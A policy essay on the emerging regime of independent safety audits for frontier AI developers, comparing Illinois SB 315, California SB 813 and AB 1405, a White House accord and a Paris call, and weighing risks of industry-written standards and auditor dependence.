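Auditors need both auditing standards, which cover how to collect evidence and stay independent, and audit criteria, which define what the company should have done. In a financial audit, the criteria are the accounting rules. Without them, an auditor could check every invoice and still not know whether the accounts were right. AI auditors can borrow many auditing standards from other fields, but they have few agreed criteria for safety.

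Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first American law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. It covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

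NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) argues that the audits the bill requires are impossible to carry out. The technology trade association told legislators that frontier safety had no recognised auditing standards, certified auditors or established methods, and that the bill set out no way to develop them. It wanted Illinois to remove the requirement, or to find out first whether the necessary expertise and standards could exist in time.

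NetChoice is right about the gap but exaggerates its effect. Much of an Illinois audit concerns facts that a competent outsider can check. The auditor has to report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. If a company promised to test for biological weapons risks before each release, an auditor doesn't need a national standard for biology tests to establish whether the company ran the test.

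The more serious problem is that a company largely chooses what the auditor will check. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the audits confirm compliance with companies' own standards. Suppose one developer promises a single multiple-choice biology exam, and another promises a study with human participants and two outside evaluations. The first runs its exam and gets a clean report. The second completes the study but only one of the evaluations, so its auditor has to report a deviation, although the developer has tested its model far more thoroughly than the first.

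Illinois wrote some useful safeguards into the law. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must get unredacted copies of everything the developer publishes under the act and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report. These rules should expose a company that breaks its promises, but they do little to make companies promise more.

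### California's rules for choosing auditors

California's legislators tried to deal with the missing standards directly. *SB 813* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) describes the bill as it stood in June. A seven-member state commission would have written standards at two levels. Auditors would have used the lower level to judge whether a system met California law, and the higher level to judge whether it substantially exceeded the legal minimum.

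The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have enough expertise to cover medicine, finance, transport and every other use of AI. It preferred the established standards organisations, which bring together thousands of specialists over many years. The Chamber and three other trade groups had also opposed a related bill, AB 1405, partly because AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards. The two positions are consistent, but together they would have delayed useful audits until a slow standards committee finished its work.

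The final version of SB 813 has no commission and does not require anyone to write safety standards. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must publish criteria for recognising expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. The agency must consider their technical skill, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. Applicants must also list the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, so the state will consider each auditor's methods but may not settle on a common one.

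The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help it identify existing standards and draft its criteria. Including competitors is sensible, because one company's engineers may notice when a rival's proposal suits the rival's products. But competitors can still share an interest in easy audits. The law lists consumer, labour and civil society groups only among those the agency should consult "as appropriate".

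AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California will open a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct covered AI audits. They may not negotiate for a job with a company they are auditing.

The dates and duties fit together badly:

| Arrangement | When auditors come in | What exists for them to apply |
|---|---|---|
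| White House accord | The signatories aim to hire them by 31 December 2026 | Companies' own minimum standards, due by 31 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits start on 1 January 2028 | The act, each company's framework and unspecified "best practices" |
| California SB 813 | Audits remain optional | Criteria for recognising auditors, due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors must register from 1 January 2029 | Rules on auditors' independence and conduct |

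California's criteria are due on the day Illinois's audits begin. Developers could use the criteria to choose a competent auditor, but they do not have to specify how much risk is acceptable.

### The White House accord

The federal government chose a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or founders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as one page long.

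The companies promised four layers of control. They will monitor their models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will check it again. An independent board committee will receive both sets of findings and make sure the company fixes any problems.

This structure is sound because each layer can catch failures in the one before it. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text does not establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. Two companies could both receive favourable audits even if their auditors checked very different things.

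According to Reuters, the companies have agreed to form their internal teams by 31 December 2026 and will aim for the board committees to review compliance by 31 January 2027. The minimum internal standards are also due by 31 January, so some committees may have to review controls that are only days old.

### The Paris call

Some of the same companies have made a similar promise to other governments. On 9 November 2026, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, together with ten AI companies. The signatories agreed to develop and follow common technical standards, according to the Canadian technology site BetaKit. The companies also promised to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems when things go wrong.

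Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) names Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the companies that signed the pledge, along with four civil society signatories. The governments of the United States and China did not sign, nor did Google or Meta. It is unclear who would enforce the pledge.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Paris call and the White House accord. They could help keep the two sets of standards compatible, so that nobody has to test the same model in two slightly different ways. They would also have more influence over the standards than companies or governments that take part in only one. The Paris pledge will mean little until the standards its signatories promised to follow are written.

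### Proposals for better audits

Several proposals would give auditors more information and access. Anthropic published one in June 2026, which the California Assembly committee summarises. Under it, evaluators would see a developer's unredacted risk report, have access to its most capable models, and receive reasonable answers to their questions. They would then publish a review saying whether they agreed with the company's assessment of each risk. This is a much better test than checking whether the company followed its own policy, because evaluators could conclude that the policy was too weak.

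Anthropic's position has changed as outside testing has developed. In 2024 it expected testing to become a legal requirement, but said nobody yet knew which standards would be appropriate and prototypes were needed to find out. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory testing by qualified third parties for cyber security, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Anthropic would gain if its practices became the model for such a law, but its earlier advice to experiment before legislating was sound.

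A discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have a federal centre license auditors and set their qualifications and standards of practice. Large developers would have to retain a licensed auditor twice a year. The auditor would assess whether the company's framework was adequate and whether the company had followed it. The centre could refer violations to the attorney general and withdraw an auditor's licence, which would give the standards much more force than they have under the accord.

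Audits don't work if auditors are afraid to criticise the companies that pay them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compared the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She suggested that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed.

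More than 200 researchers and evaluators have called for standards under which evaluators control what they publish, disclose their conflicts of interest, and get the same access as a company's own safety staff. Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to advise California by November on whether to define an adequate audit.

Legal pressure may make some audits worse. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law. A developer that once invited evaluators to look for any weakness might start giving them a fixed list of questions. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by letting auditors report problems outside the agreed list, as Anthropic's proposal largely does.

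### Who benefits from writing first?

Companies' safety policies are the clearest case of a voluntary practice that became law. California, New York and Illinois now require large developers to publish similar frameworks. Legislators could work from an existing kind of document, and companies already had staff who knew how to produce one. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects that companies prepared for the California and New York laws will need only modest changes to meet most of the Illinois requirements.

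But the states mostly required developers to have a safety policy and follow it, and left the content to them. Each company still decides which capabilities are too dangerous and which safeguards are good enough. Developers helped establish this approach by writing their policies first. It is harder to decide how much risk the public should accept. In its testimony, NetChoice criticized vague wording in the Illinois bill by asking whether a 0.1% chance of catastrophe would count as reasonable, or 0.01%. The question is fair, and no working group has given lawmakers an agreed answer.

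Industry can also weaken a law when no standard exists. New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement similar to the one in Illinois, but the state dropped it after months of negotiation in which industry had heavy influence, according to the NYU Stern Center. In California, the Assembly committee concluded that the main obstacle to mandatory audits was the lack of a framework setting out who could conduct them and by what standards. Opponents of regulation can cite a lack of standards as a reason for delay, so experts who wait for a law before drafting standards may make that law less likely.

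The danger of industry influence depends on how much legal effect a standard has. Early standards are much safer when a public authority can reject assessments made under them. Under California's proposed immunity, a weak certification rule could have prevented an injured person from winning any compensation. Under the final law, a court is not bound by the audit. The Commission can likewise test a company's model even if the company has signed the Code.

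The White House accord will test this soon. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the accord's text acknowledges the measures could later become part of laws or regulations. If Congress legislates in 2027, the companies' minimum standards may be the easiest text to copy. The accord leaves the companies to write those standards and doesn't promise a public comment period or a role for anyone else in drafting them.
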